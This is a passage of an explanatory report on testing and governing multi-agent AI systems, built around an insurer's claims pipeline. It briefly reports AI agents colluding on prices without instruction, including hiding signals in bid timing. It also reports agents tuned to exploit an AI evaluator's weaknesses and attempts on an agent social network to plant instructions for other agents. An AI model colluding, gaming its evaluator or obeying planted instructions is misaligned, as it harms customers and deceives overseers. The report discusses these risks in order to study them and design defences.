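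This is a single case with older models, but the agents came from different companies, so it is a reason not to rely too much on mixing vendors. The insurer's pipeline could fail in a similar way. If the triage agent copies the wrong storm date into its own notes, the assessment agent will find two records that agree on the wrong date.

Letting agents discuss their work is not a dependable solution either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline whose later stages settled on a confident forecast without checking that the earlier stages had found real evidence. In another case, the agents criticised each other's forecasts, and the criticism suppressed a correct minority view.

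### When simple handoffs are enough

Much of this evidence comes from teams of agents that most companies don't run. When a router only passes a customer to a specialist agent, the specialist works under almost the same conditions as in its own test, and there is no vote or long chain in which errors could combine. Testing the router and each specialist separately may then be nearly enough, as long as the specialists don't share a database that they can all change.

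Structured handoffs, in which software checks a record with fixed fields before the next agent starts, can make longer chains safer too. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight but leaves out the departure airport. If the request is free text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is leaving from head office and books the wrong flight. With a form, the empty field stops the booking until the chatbot has asked for the airport. Reid and colleagues rate structured handoffs among the most effective measures against failures that spread from agent to agent.

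The measured benefits of structured, validated handoffs vary a lot. Barrak compared pipelines that used them with simpler ones. On programming questions, accuracy for one combination of models rose from 61% to 98%. On logic questions, no combination gained more than about 4 points in the main comparison. Costs were roughly two to three times those of a single model.

Most of the 36-point gain seems to come from how the structured version prompted the model for an answer, rather than from handoffs. The planner in that combination was already right about 96% of the time before it handed anything over, while the same model answering alone was right only 54% of the time.

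Strict formats also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system that had to produce output in a set format and found that format errors made up about 22% to 57% of its failures with a small, older model. Larger models are probably much better at following formats. Format errors are also easy to notice, so the insurer may prefer them to silent failures.

The more serious limit is that a complete form can still be wrong. The record of the misdated storm had every field filled in, and its date was a real calendar date. Cemri and colleagues think that better message formats are often not enough, because agents fail to work out what other agents need to know. The insurer could add a field for the customer's exact words about the date, so the next agent could at least compare them with the recorded date.

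### Does adding more governance help?

If agents behave badly together, an organisation may want to give them more rules. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested one version of this on administrative tasks in healthcare. They compared how many tasks an agent completed with and without an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters placed before the task. The procedure covered matters such as which decisions the agent must leave to people.

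| Model and task | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, requests for advance approval of treatment | 24% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same task | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, the same task | 28% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, care management | 25% | 8% |

Each percentage comes from only 24 or 25 tasks, so differences of a few tasks could easily be due to chance. The procedure also made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse at reviewing whether an insurer should cover a treatment, lowering its average score by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

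On a weaker model, a single sentence worked better than the full procedure. The sentence told the agent to re-read everything it wrote to a system to confirm that the change had been saved. The average score rose from 0.43 to 0.59 with the sentence and fell to 0.39 with the full procedure. Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure competes with the task for the model's capacity. This is plausible, but the comparison covered 20 tasks and the result was not statistically significant.

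These results have little bearing on governance more broadly, because Johnson and Naimi tested written instructions but not rules enforced by software or approval by people. They also measured task completion, not harm, and did not examine how agents affect one another. The results give good reason to doubt that a longer list of instructions makes an agent better, but they don't justify dropping payment limits.

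More specific instructions seem to work better. Opus 4.8 completed 68% of the advance approval requests when it had a description of what the relevant policy required in each case. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a waiting list or a later appointment. Instructions that included a rule against this raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

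Software worked better than written rules for the group orders. Teams given house rules against overriding other agents and checking out early still did much worse than the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the failed episodes then succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged. An organisation can only write rules this specific after testing its agents together and learning how they fail as a group.

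### Testing the whole system

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes have no real effect, and then making the tests gradually more realistic. The insurer could do this in four steps:

1. Run the three agents together on old claims whose correct outcomes are known, with the payment tool disconnected.
2. Introduce faults on purpose and see how far they spread.
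3. Add agents that play customers, and let the system run through several weeks of simulated claims, because some failures take time to build up.
4. Give the pipeline a small share of real claims, with a person checking every payment, and increase the share only if the results are good.

The second step, injecting faults, is where a system test differs most from a set of separate tests. For the claims pipeline, the faults might include these:

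| Injected fault | What should happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change the storm date in the intake record | The pipeline compares the date with the customer's message and stops | The assessment agent trusts the record and pays |
| Take the triage agent offline | Claims wait, and a member of staff gets an alert | Claims skip triage or disappear |
| Make the policy database return two different end dates | The assessment agent refers the claim to a person | It picks one date and doesn't mention the other |
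| Deliver a customer's correction just before payment | The payment waits until the agent has read it | The agent pays on the old information |

The testers record whether the system stops each fault from spreading, recovers from it or makes it worse. The first fault in the table tests the assumption that later agents catch earlier mistakes.

A single run of each test is not enough. A system that fails 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of passing 30 runs in a row, so 30 clean runs rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and even a 1% rate would mean 100 wrong decisions in every 10,000 claims. The insurer should also look at its worst runs, as Srinivasan and colleagues did, since an average can hide a few very bad ones.

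This testing is expensive. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once each with teams of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Testing three claims-handling agents would take far fewer, but the insurer would have to repeat at least part of the testing whenever it changed a model or added a link. It could save money by using most of its test runs on the handoffs that lead to payments and refusals.

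### AI evaluators that share the system's errors

Organisations often use another language model to judge the results of these runs. Kim and colleagues studied models that marked other models' answers using their own answers as the key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right when they had made the same mistake. This effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

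If the insurer's evaluator misreads dates in the same way as the intake agent, it will approve the wrong record, and the test results will look excellent despite the error. Adding more AI judges helps less than one might hope, as the panel of nine showed. Reid and colleagues also warn that if developers adjust an agent until the evaluator scores it highly, the agent may end up exploiting the evaluator's weaknesses rather than doing the job well.

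The insurer can avoid some of this by using an AI evaluator only where it has to. When testers inject a fault, they already know the right outcome, so ordinary software can check whether the payment went through. Paliskara and colleagues scored all their main outcomes this way, using system records.

For questions that need judgement, such as whether a letter to a customer is misleading, people should mark a sample and compare their verdicts with the evaluator's. Cemri and colleagues did this for the AI model that labelled failures in their study. It matched the human experts on 94% of labels but found only 77% of the failures they had marked. Most labels record that a particular failure did not occur, so an evaluator can miss many failures and still have high overall accuracy.

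Some research on multi-agent systems has the same weakness of relying on AI judges. Srinivasan and colleagues used a Claude model to identify diffusion of responsibility among Claude agents. Paliskara and colleagues used AI judges to decide when agents had made things up or interfered with each other's work without consent, and did not check those judgements against human ones. The main results of both studies, the sepsis scores and the group outcomes, are more reliable because they did not depend on an AI judge.

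### Why there is no accepted test standard

Reid and colleagues list testing methods and standards for multi-agent systems among the open problems. Deciding what to test is difficult. The claims pipeline nominally has three agents, but it also has a shared database, perhaps a complaints agent, and customers' agents that come and go. Testing agents from several organisations together would also require those organisations to cooperate. The system can change after the test as people add links and the agents adapt to one another.

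The number of possible situations also grows very quickly with the number of agents, so testers have to simplify. The more they simplify, the less the results show about the real system. Srinivasan and colleagues' findings are a particular problem for the idea of a single standard benchmark, because Mythos Preview ranked last of five models on the sepsis task and first on the news recommender.

Researchers also have not settled on a baseline for multi-agent systems. Srinivasan and colleagues use a single agent doing the same task, while Paliskara and colleagues use a coordinator that knows everyone's requests. Both baselines are sensible for finding what goes wrong in a team, but neither sets a level of safety that an insurer could call acceptable, since a single agent can be unsafe too.

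A standard for test reports would be easier to agree on than a pass mark. It could require testers to state which agents and links they included, which faults they injected, how many times they ran each test, and whether a person, a program or another model judged the results. Buyers could then at least distinguish a supplier that ran each agent alone 30 times from one that ran the whole pipeline 300 times.

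## Rules shared between organisations

Suppose the insurer lets its assessment agent arrange repairs with agents belonging to 30 roofing companies. If a roofer's agent starts sending inflated quotes, the insurer cannot read that agent's instructions, search its logs or switch it off, but it can refuse the quotes or stop dealing with the roofer. It may also be unable to cancel a job its agent has already accepted, because the roofer may have bought the tiles.

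Some problems are hard to see from inside any one company. After a storm, for example, several insurers' AI agents might each book three roofers per house to be safe and cancel two later. Roofers would then seem to have no free days for weeks, but each insurer would see only its own bookings, which look sensible. An insurer that booked one roofer per house would help everyone else slightly but leave its own customers worse off, so the insurers need rules that all of them follow.

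### Agreements, protocols and shared infrastructure

- An agreement is what the members promise one another. The roofers might promise that a quote stays valid for 14 days, and the insurers that they won't book more than one roofer per house.
- A protocol is a fixed way for agents to exchange messages, so that software from different companies can read them.
- Shared infrastructure is the set of systems that all members rely on. It can include a registry of members' agents, signed logs, a test environment, and circuit breakers, which slow or pause activity automatically when it passes a limit.

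Each of these does little without the others. Suppose a roofer's agent sends a correctly formatted message with a completion date of 12 May. The roofer means the day the roof becomes watertight, but the insurer's agent takes it as the day all the work ends, and tells the customer to move back in. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence. A format check would not catch it, because 12 May is a valid date, so the agreement has to define "completion date". Similarly, a promise to hold quotes for 14 days is hard to enforce if nobody can prove what an agent quoted.

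### Joined logs and joint tests

Suppose a roofer bills $9,000 for a job that the insurer's records show at $900. Each company's log matches its own figure. To compare the logs, the companies need a common job number and a way to identify which company each agent acts for.

Reid and colleagues also recommend that each company sign its own part of the record with a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a key can make but anyone can check. If the insurer kept the roofer's signed message and it reads $9,000, the mistake happened on the insurer's side. The signature proves only that the roofer committed to the entry, not that the entry is true. The companies can keep their logs separate and exchange only the entries about the disputed job, which protects other customers' data.

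Testing has a similar problem. The insurer can build stand-ins for the roofers' agents, perhaps from copies of its own agent, but a copy would interpret "completion date" the way the insurer does, so the test would pass without revealing any mismatch. In a joint test, the members instead run their real agents in a shared sandbox and share the results. They can also plant a malicious instruction in one agent to see whether it spreads.

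Companies may be reluctant to take part, since a roofer's agent could reveal the lowest price the roofer would accept. Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a few other agents and, six months later, competes with dozens.

### How MCP and Agent2Agent work

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools. If the assessment agent needs weather records, the exchange goes roughly like this:

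1. The software around the agent connects to an MCP server, a program that sits in front of the weather database.
2. The server returns a list of what it offers, such as a search by postcode and date.
3. The model proposes a search, and the agent's software sends it to the server in a fixed format.
4. The server runs the search and returns the result, which becomes part of the model's context.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed, connects agents to one another:

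1. A roofer publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what its agent can do and where to reach it.
2. The insurer's agent reads the card and sends the roofer's agent a task, such as quoting for a damaged roof.
3. The two agents exchange messages about the task, for example to ask for photographs.
4. The roofer's agent returns the quote.

A draft circulated at the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body) describes the two protocols as complementary. It notes that neither defines a way to discover agents across organisations, or a chain of delegation that outsiders can verify. An Agent Card is an organisation's own description of its agent, so it is about as reliable as the organisation's website.

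### Five protocols and six governance requirements

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examines how much governance such protocols contain. Besides MCP and A2A, it covers ACP, an IBM format for structured messages and negotiation; ANP, which routes messages through networks of agents; and ERC-8004, a draft for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

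They drew up six requirements from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems and rules such as the EU's AI Act. They then read each specification as it stood in June 2026 and marked each requirement as supported, partial or absent. They counted only what the specification itself defines, not what a company could build on top of it.

| Requirement | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
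| Membership: admitting and removing participants, assigning roles | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Deliberation: structured argument and challenge | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Keeping minority views in the record | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Escalation to a human, with conditions for when | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
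| Audit: a tamper-evident log that allows replay | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

None of the 30 entries is "supported". A2A has one "partial" entry, for membership, because companies can list Agent Cards in directories but A2A has no procedure for admitting or expelling anyone.

Some of the marks are debatable. MCP lets a server ask a person for input partway through a tool call, but Kang and Diponegoro count human escalation as absent because no rule determines when a decision must go to a person. They also count audit as absent in A2A, although it has an optional extension that links records across systems, but give MCP a "partial" for audit, mostly because it keeps track of a session. The MCP audit mark may already be out of date. According to the minutes of a July meeting (IETF, 2026), a participant pointed out that the next version of MCP removes sessions.

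Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that "partial" involves judgement, that the specifications change quickly, and that their requirements come from Western theory. A bigger limitation for deployers is that the paper defines governance as the way a community of agents reaches collective decisions. The insurer wants to know which roofers are members, when a person must step in, and what happened when something went wrong, so the gaps in membership, escalation and audit matter much more to it than the lack of voting.

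They argue that without governance features in the protocols, every application will have to build its own. This seems right for record formats, since companies could agree on how to record that a member was expelled or that a person vetoed a payment. The rules themselves probably belong in agreements, because the grounds for expelling a roofer would differ from those for expelling a bank. A2A already allows extensions that could carry the records, although Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one for governance.

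### What the standards bodies are working on

There are enough separate efforts that the IETF scheduled a session in March 2026 to list and coordinate them, including work at other bodies (Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*). Still, Flanagan (2026) finds less direct duplication than one might expect (*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*).

The IETF has at least three relevant efforts:

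- Web Bot Auth is developing a cryptographic way for automated visitors to show a website which company or product they belong to. The IETF's *WG Action*, the notice that formed the group, gives protection against impersonation as one reason. This could tell the insurer that a visitor is a particular company's assistant, but not that a particular customer sent it.
- The charter in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), approved by October, covers how to find an agent and learn how to contact it. Managing agents' identities and evaluating trust are outside its initial scope. In July, a participant quoted in the IETF (2026) minutes complained of "no plan to solve anything difficult". This is a fair description, though a group with a narrow task is also more likely to finish it.
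- A proposed group on agent communication would work on how agents keep track of a shared task across several companies. At the July meeting, 154 people supported forming a group with the draft charter and 51 opposed it, but only 38 thought the initial scope was correct, against 124 who did not. Most people apparently wanted the group before they agreed on what it should do. Only 42 said they were willing to implement its protocols.

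One participant in the July meeting asked how anyone would identify who was responsible for an agent after its session ended and its credentials expired. The insurer would face the same problem in a dispute that starts months after a repair. The proponents expected groups working on identity and authorisation to handle much of this.

MCP and A2A now both belong to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, rather than to the companies that created them. This raises a question that another participant put to the IETF: why would the MCP and A2A communities rebuild their work on top of a new IETF layer?

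The draft charter of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) Semantic Agent Communication Community Group covers identity, delegation, agents' intentions and logs whose meaning software can interpret. If the group succeeded, its work might help with problems like the completion date. But a community group can only publish proposals, which have to go through a separate process to become W3C standards.

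The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published South's paper on agent identity. Citing that paper, Reid and colleagues warn that identity systems are vulnerable to vendor lock-in. If the insurer buys its agents from one vendor and half the roofers buy theirs from another, their agents may be unable to check each other's credentials. No institution has clearly taken on the job of connecting the vendors' systems.

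Work on payments seems to be further along. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, wants every agent that buys something to have a verifiable identity, limits set by the person it acts for, and authority that this person can withdraw. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues for this in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) and cites Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as contributions. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase.

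Payments are an easier case because a bank already knows who holds the card. A signed limit of $200 shows that the customer allowed the agent to spend up to $200, but not that the agent bought the right thing.

### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

Suppose three companies sell the same heater in an online marketplace that bans price collusion. Each heater costs the seller $70. Customers buy 300 a day from the cheapest seller, or 100 from each seller if the prices are equal. Each company's pricing agent has a single instruction to maximise that company's profit. All three currently charge $100, so each company earns 100 × $30 = $3,000 a day.

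If one agent cuts its price to $95 and the other two take a day to react, its company sells all 300 heaters that day and earns 300 × $25 = $7,500, which is $4,500 more than usual. Then the others match the price, and each company earns 100 × $25 = $2,500 a day, $500 less than before the cut. Nine days at the matched price cancel the first company's gain, and from the tenth day it is worse off than if it had kept its old price.

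If the others match the lower price within an hour, the extra profit is only about $190, and later losses cancel it in nine hours. The faster the agents react to one another, the less any of them gains from competing on price. If an agent tries a higher price, the others may follow. The sellers can therefore end up with high prices even though no agent sent another a message and nobody asked for this result.

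Reid and colleagues, who describe a similar marketplace, call this tacit collusion. They distinguish it from explicit collusion, in which agents openly discuss a strategy, and from steganographic collusion, in which agents hide signals, for example in the timing of their bids. Reading the agents' messages would be most useful against explicit collusion.

A seller can read its own agent's written reasoning and might find a line such as "if I cut the price, the others will match it". But a sensible human manager would think the same, so the line is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The seller can also watch its rivals' public prices, but it cannot see their agents' instructions or whether they rent the same model. It also has little reason to investigate, because it benefits from the high prices and its customers pay them. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace to make monitoring compulsory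 for all sellers and to collect the results.

The marketplace records every seller's price changes. It can check whether rivals match each cut within minutes, and whether prices are higher in categories where several agents compete than in those where people set the prices. Suspicious patterns could still have innocent explanations. If the wholesale price of heaters rises by $10, competitive sellers will all raise their prices at about the same time, and the marketplace may not know that their costs have risen.

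In the example from Reid and colleagues, monitoring detects the collusion and an automatic circuit breaker suspends the agents. Real cases would probably be less clear, and suspending three honest sellers could leave customers without heaters in winter. The marketplace could instead limit how often agents may change prices, so that a price cut brings in more customers before competitors match it. It may not be eager to do either, since a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more per heater when prices are high.

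*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) names collusion as one of three main failure modes of multi-agent systems, alongside miscoordination and conflict. The strongest field evidence that Reid and colleagues cite comes from older pricing software rather than language models. In German petrol markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

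In one simulation, pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level. In another, agents running on GPT-4o developed simple signals of the kind that hidden collusion would need. Kang and Diponegoro cite an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a system of governance rules reduced collusion among agents from 50% to 5.6%. So language-model agents can collude without instructions, and shared rules can apparently reduce collusion. It is still unknown how often agents collude in real marketplaces, which may have dozens of sellers and constantly changing products.

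### Open environments and the missing issuer

An open environment has no marketplace to vouch for participants. Suppose an agent contacts the insurer through its web form and claims to act for a policyholder. Ideally, the agent would present a credential, which is a signed statement from an issuer about who is behind it. The insurer's software can easily check the signature, but the check is useful only if the insurer trusts the issuer. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards for such credentials mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents.

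Reid and colleagues compare this with Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the right domain. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic, and secure connections became nearly universal. Nobody has built an equivalent for agents, and they think no single party has the standing or the funding to build one.

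The comparison is helpful but breaks down in several places:

- Let's Encrypt only has to check that an applicant controls a domain, for example by asking for a particular file on the website. There is no equally simple test for which person answers for an agent.
- A few browser makers decide which issuers count, and their browsers warn users about sites without a valid certificate. Nobody has similar influence over which agents other agents deal with, and people who run agents on their own computers may have no issuer at all.
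- Without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem, but Reid and colleagues say this does not work well for agents that run for a long time.
- A fraudulent shop can have a perfectly valid certificate. A credential for an agent would similarly tell the insurer whom to pursue, without showing that the claim is honest.

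The insurer doesn't need a universal issuer for many of its own customers. It already knows its policyholders, so it could let them log in and give their chosen agent a credential for filing claims on their policy. This wouldn't help with strangers, such as a neighbour whose car was hit by tiles from an insured roof.

Reputation scores are a poor substitute for identity. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. So a hundred good reviews of a roofer's agent might all come from the roofer's own agents. Reid and colleagues also cite a study that found 506 attempts on the site within 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. They advise treating every counterparty in open environments as untrusted, however cooperative it seems.

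### Who can supply what a single deployer cannot

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) covers principles and practical steps for governing multi-agent AI, and draws on a workshop with the Brookings Institution. It calls for action in five areas:

- Identify: standard IDs for agents, registries of models, and infrastructure for tracing who is responsible.
- Evaluate: tests of how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude or come into conflict.
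- Monitor: continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of the agents.
- Report: ways to identify and report incidents before they spread.
- Incentivise: liability, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

The list came from a workshop of 40 experts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*, so it reflects informed opinion more than tests of what works. It overlaps heavily with Reid and colleagues' recommendations.

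Most of the five areas would need thresholds, meaning points at which a duty begins or a safeguard acts. In the heater marketplace, someone has to decide how closely prices must move together before the marketplace investigates. If the threshold is too low, it will keep suspecting honest sellers, and if it is too high, customers may overpay for months. Secrecy is another difficulty. Reid and colleagues want the trigger for circuit breakers on shared resources hidden so that agents cannot game it, but then honest members cannot tell how close they are to it.

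The Foundation's seminar on the memo also discussed who should carry out each action. There are roughly three candidates: voluntary coalitions, platforms and public authorities.

Voluntary coalitions work best when every member gains from following the rule. A roofer that uses the common message format gets more work, so nobody has to force it to. Coalitions work badly when a member gains by breaking a rule that the others keep, as insurers do when they book three roofers per house. Reid and colleagues similarly note that agents that hold back from using a shared resource soon lose out to those that don't. Coalitions can also be slow even when the benefits are clear. Shikiar notes that US card fraud losses had passed $16 billion by 2014, before the industry moved to chip cards, years after other countries.

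Platforms can enforce their rules because they can expel members, and they can see activity across all their members. They are probably the best available option for dealing with tacit collusion or double booking. But a platform's owner may profit from the behaviour the platform is supposed to stop, and the platform has no authority elsewhere, so an agent suspended from one marketplace can carry on in another.

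Public authorities can compel unwilling companies, including platforms, to take part, but they tend to move slowly. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* suggests that registries, system IDs and central incident reporting could form the basis of public oversight, and uses maritime law as a model for cooperation between countries. The parallel is only partly useful, because a ship eventually has to enter a port, where officials can inspect it, while an agent can keep running in a country that has no such rules.

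Dividing the work among several kinds of organisation seems most realistic. Standards bodies can supply the formats and platforms can run the monitoring. A public authority could require platforms to share what they find, and could help fund a credential issuer. Reid and colleagues think a standards body might run that issuer in partnership with government.

Failures that spread across several platforms are the hardest for any one platform to stop alone. Suppose a compromised tool sends false repair prices to agents in five marketplaces. One marketplace can cut off the tool for its own members, but the agents in the other four keep using it. The five would have to agree in advance on who can order a halt, how to notify one another and how to undo the affected transactions. Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought operators together to work this out. It is also unclear what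 legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone's business and turned out to be wrong.

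## How organisations decide whether to deploy

Many of the shared rules and institutions that would make agents safer do not exist yet, so each organisation has to decide whether to deploy without them. The insurer can limit its claims pipeline, test it and make someone accountable for it, but the pipeline will still make some wrong payments and refusals, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

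### Accepting a risk

Risk acceptance is a decision to go ahead despite the risk that remains after the organisation has applied its controls. It differs from compliance, which means meeting the rules that apply, and from safety, which depends on how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. The insurer could comply with every rule and still run an unsafe pipeline, or run a very safe one that breaks the law because nobody told customers they were dealing with AI. If the head of claims signs a form accepting a 1% error rate, that does not lower the rate.

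The person who accepts a risk often doesn't bear it. Suppose the pipeline handles 10,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them, worth $3,000 each on average. If only one in ten of these customers appeals, the insurer pays 10 of the 100 claims and keeps the $270,000 it owes the other 90 customers. This error looks profitable if the insurer considers only its own finances, so it has to count its customers' losses as well as its own to judge whether the risk is tolerable.

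### Why a list of activities does not work

An ordinary pre-deployment assessment lists what the system will do and with which data, then examines each item. This works well for a program that copies figures from invoices but badly for agents, because the best reason to use an agent is that nobody can write that list in advance. The World Economic Forum suggests that an agent is probably appropriate when an organisation can clearly describe the goal and the constraints but not the steps.

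Even a modest agent that has ten tools and makes six calls has a million possible sequences of calls. An agent that operates a web browser has even more options, since IMDA points out that it can do anything a person could do with a computer and a browser. Reid and colleagues add that an agent may interpret an instruction differently from the person who wrote it, and that nobody can fully prevent this at the design stage. In *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, IBM similarly argues that reviews before launch miss delegation, tool use and actions that compound. IBM sells AI governance products, but its argument doesn't depend on buying them.

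Assessors can instead list what an agent's tools and permissions allow it to do. IMDA calls this the agent's action-space and separates it from autonomy, which is how far the agent chooses its own steps. The insurer can list the systems its assessment agent can reach and record whether the agent can change anything in them, even though it can't list every way the agent might investigate a claim.

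Such a list gives an upper limit on the harm, which may be very high. An agent with access to payments could in principle pay thousands of invalid claims. The organisation then has to lower the limit, find evidence that the harm will stay well below it, get someone else to share the loss, or decide not to deploy the agent.

### Narrowing the task and borrowing other methods

The best documented cases are the company case studies in Singapore's framework. Singapore's digital ministry asked for examples of how organisations can deploy agents responsibly (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), so companies had little reason to submit failures. None of the five cases discussed here gives an error rate. The cases are good evidence of what organisations choose to do, but they only weakly support the conclusion that it works.

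Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, limits its agents to drafting the memo that staff must write on where each customer's wealth came from. The agents read tax documents, annual reports and property records, but start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. They make no decisions about credit or taking on customers, and people check the figures and approve the memo. The bank can therefore assess the system much as it would any drafting aid. In Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*, a Bank of England representative similarly described its approach as "a copilot, not an autopilot".

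Narrowing an agent's role gives up much of what it could do and doesn't remove its influence. If the agents overlook a company that the customer owns, the reviewer gets a memo that looks complete. So the assessment should cover how often reviewers catch omissions, as well as who signs the memo.

Other organisations borrow methods from fields that already deal with unpredictable things:

- From security, IMDA recommends threat modelling, in which engineers work out how an attacker might take over the system, and taint tracing, in which they follow untrusted data through it. The insurer could trace the text of a repair invoice from the upload to the payment. This would show where a hidden instruction might reach an agent, but engineers looking for attackers could easily overlook an honest mistake about a date.
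- From model risk management, banks can take the practice of ranking statistical models by risk, validating them, monitoring them and approving changes. IBM proposes putting agents into this system. But validation traditionally concentrates on a model's outputs, while much of an agent's risk comes from its tools. US regulators also left agents out of their latest guidance on models.
- From supplier management, an organisation can take the habit of restricting what it cannot inspect. The pharmaceutical company MSD uses software from many vendors, some of it with built-in agents. By default, MSD confines each vendor's agents to that vendor's own product, because a vendor may not have tested what happens when its agent acts on another company's platform.

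MSD's rule is the most relevant of these to multi-agent systems because it prevents links between agents that nobody has tested together. The drawback is that its agents need an exception to carry a task from one vendor's product to another's.

Banks also want to be able to adapt the practices they take from others. In a response to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorgan Chase asked for descriptions of good practice that are concrete enough to use but don't prescribe particular techniques, partly because some controls depend on what suppliers can offer. A large bank naturally prefers flexible rules, but the point about suppliers is fair, since the insurer can't log activity that its vendor's software doesn't expose.

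### Widening in stages, and refusing

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced coding agents in stages. From October 2025, it gave two agents only to its own developers, for use on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through MCP. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a controlled way to reach approved MCP servers, and had testers attack it. The second stage extends the agents to developers at other agencies and then to outside contractors.

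The first stage also led GovTech to change its plans. Constant approval requests were tiring people out, so GovTech let developers run agents in a sandbox where some commands need no approval. This is a good way to relax a control because it replaces the human check with a technical limit.

Dayos, a company that automates business software, sorted its internal IT requests into tiers before it let an agent handle them. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

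| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample later |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to data mappings, failed connections | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | People only |

The tiers are useful only if each request is classified well. Dayos treats everything in tier 1 as reversible, which is debatable. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, Dayos can reset it again, but the impostor may already have read the files. Asking the user to confirm the request wouldn't prevent this, because the impostor would be the one confirming it. The boundary between tiers 1 and 3 is also unclear, because granting an access request usually changes somebody's permissions.

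Tier 3 is a documented case of refusal. Dayos considers these actions too risky for agents at their current maturity and will reconsider once safeguards have improved and been shown to work in real use. It does not specify how much improvement would be enough.

It is hard for an organisation to avoid agents entirely. The World Economic Forum notes that employees can now build agents with simple tools, and that useful ones may spread between teams. A company that bans agents without offering an alternative could end up with agents it doesn't know about. The insurer also can't avoid customers' agents while it keeps a public web form.

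### Asking someone else to vouch or pay

An organisation can also require a certificate, such as one for AIUC-1, before it deploys a system. The certificate helps most when it covers the links between agents as well as the agents themselves.

Insurance moves part of the loss from a failure to someone else without making the failure less likely. The claims insurer would be the customer, buying cover for its own mistakes. This cover became harder to rely on in 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through US general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover.

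An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI is not much safer. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, where such policies could lead to disputed claims. Cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, and Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that agents are raising new questions. If an agent pays the wrong people using permissions its owner gave it, it isn't clear whether that counts as a hack.

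A company that loses insurance cover without noticing has in effect taken on a risk that nobody chose. Erin Kenneally thinks this has happened to many companies (quoted in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in the gap, but her view fits the other reports.

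New firms are trying to fill the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen, and insure the company against those it fails to block. Harbor would have a reason to monitor well because it would pay for what it missed. As with AIUC, this incentive applies only to losses that somebody claims.

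### One decision, field by field

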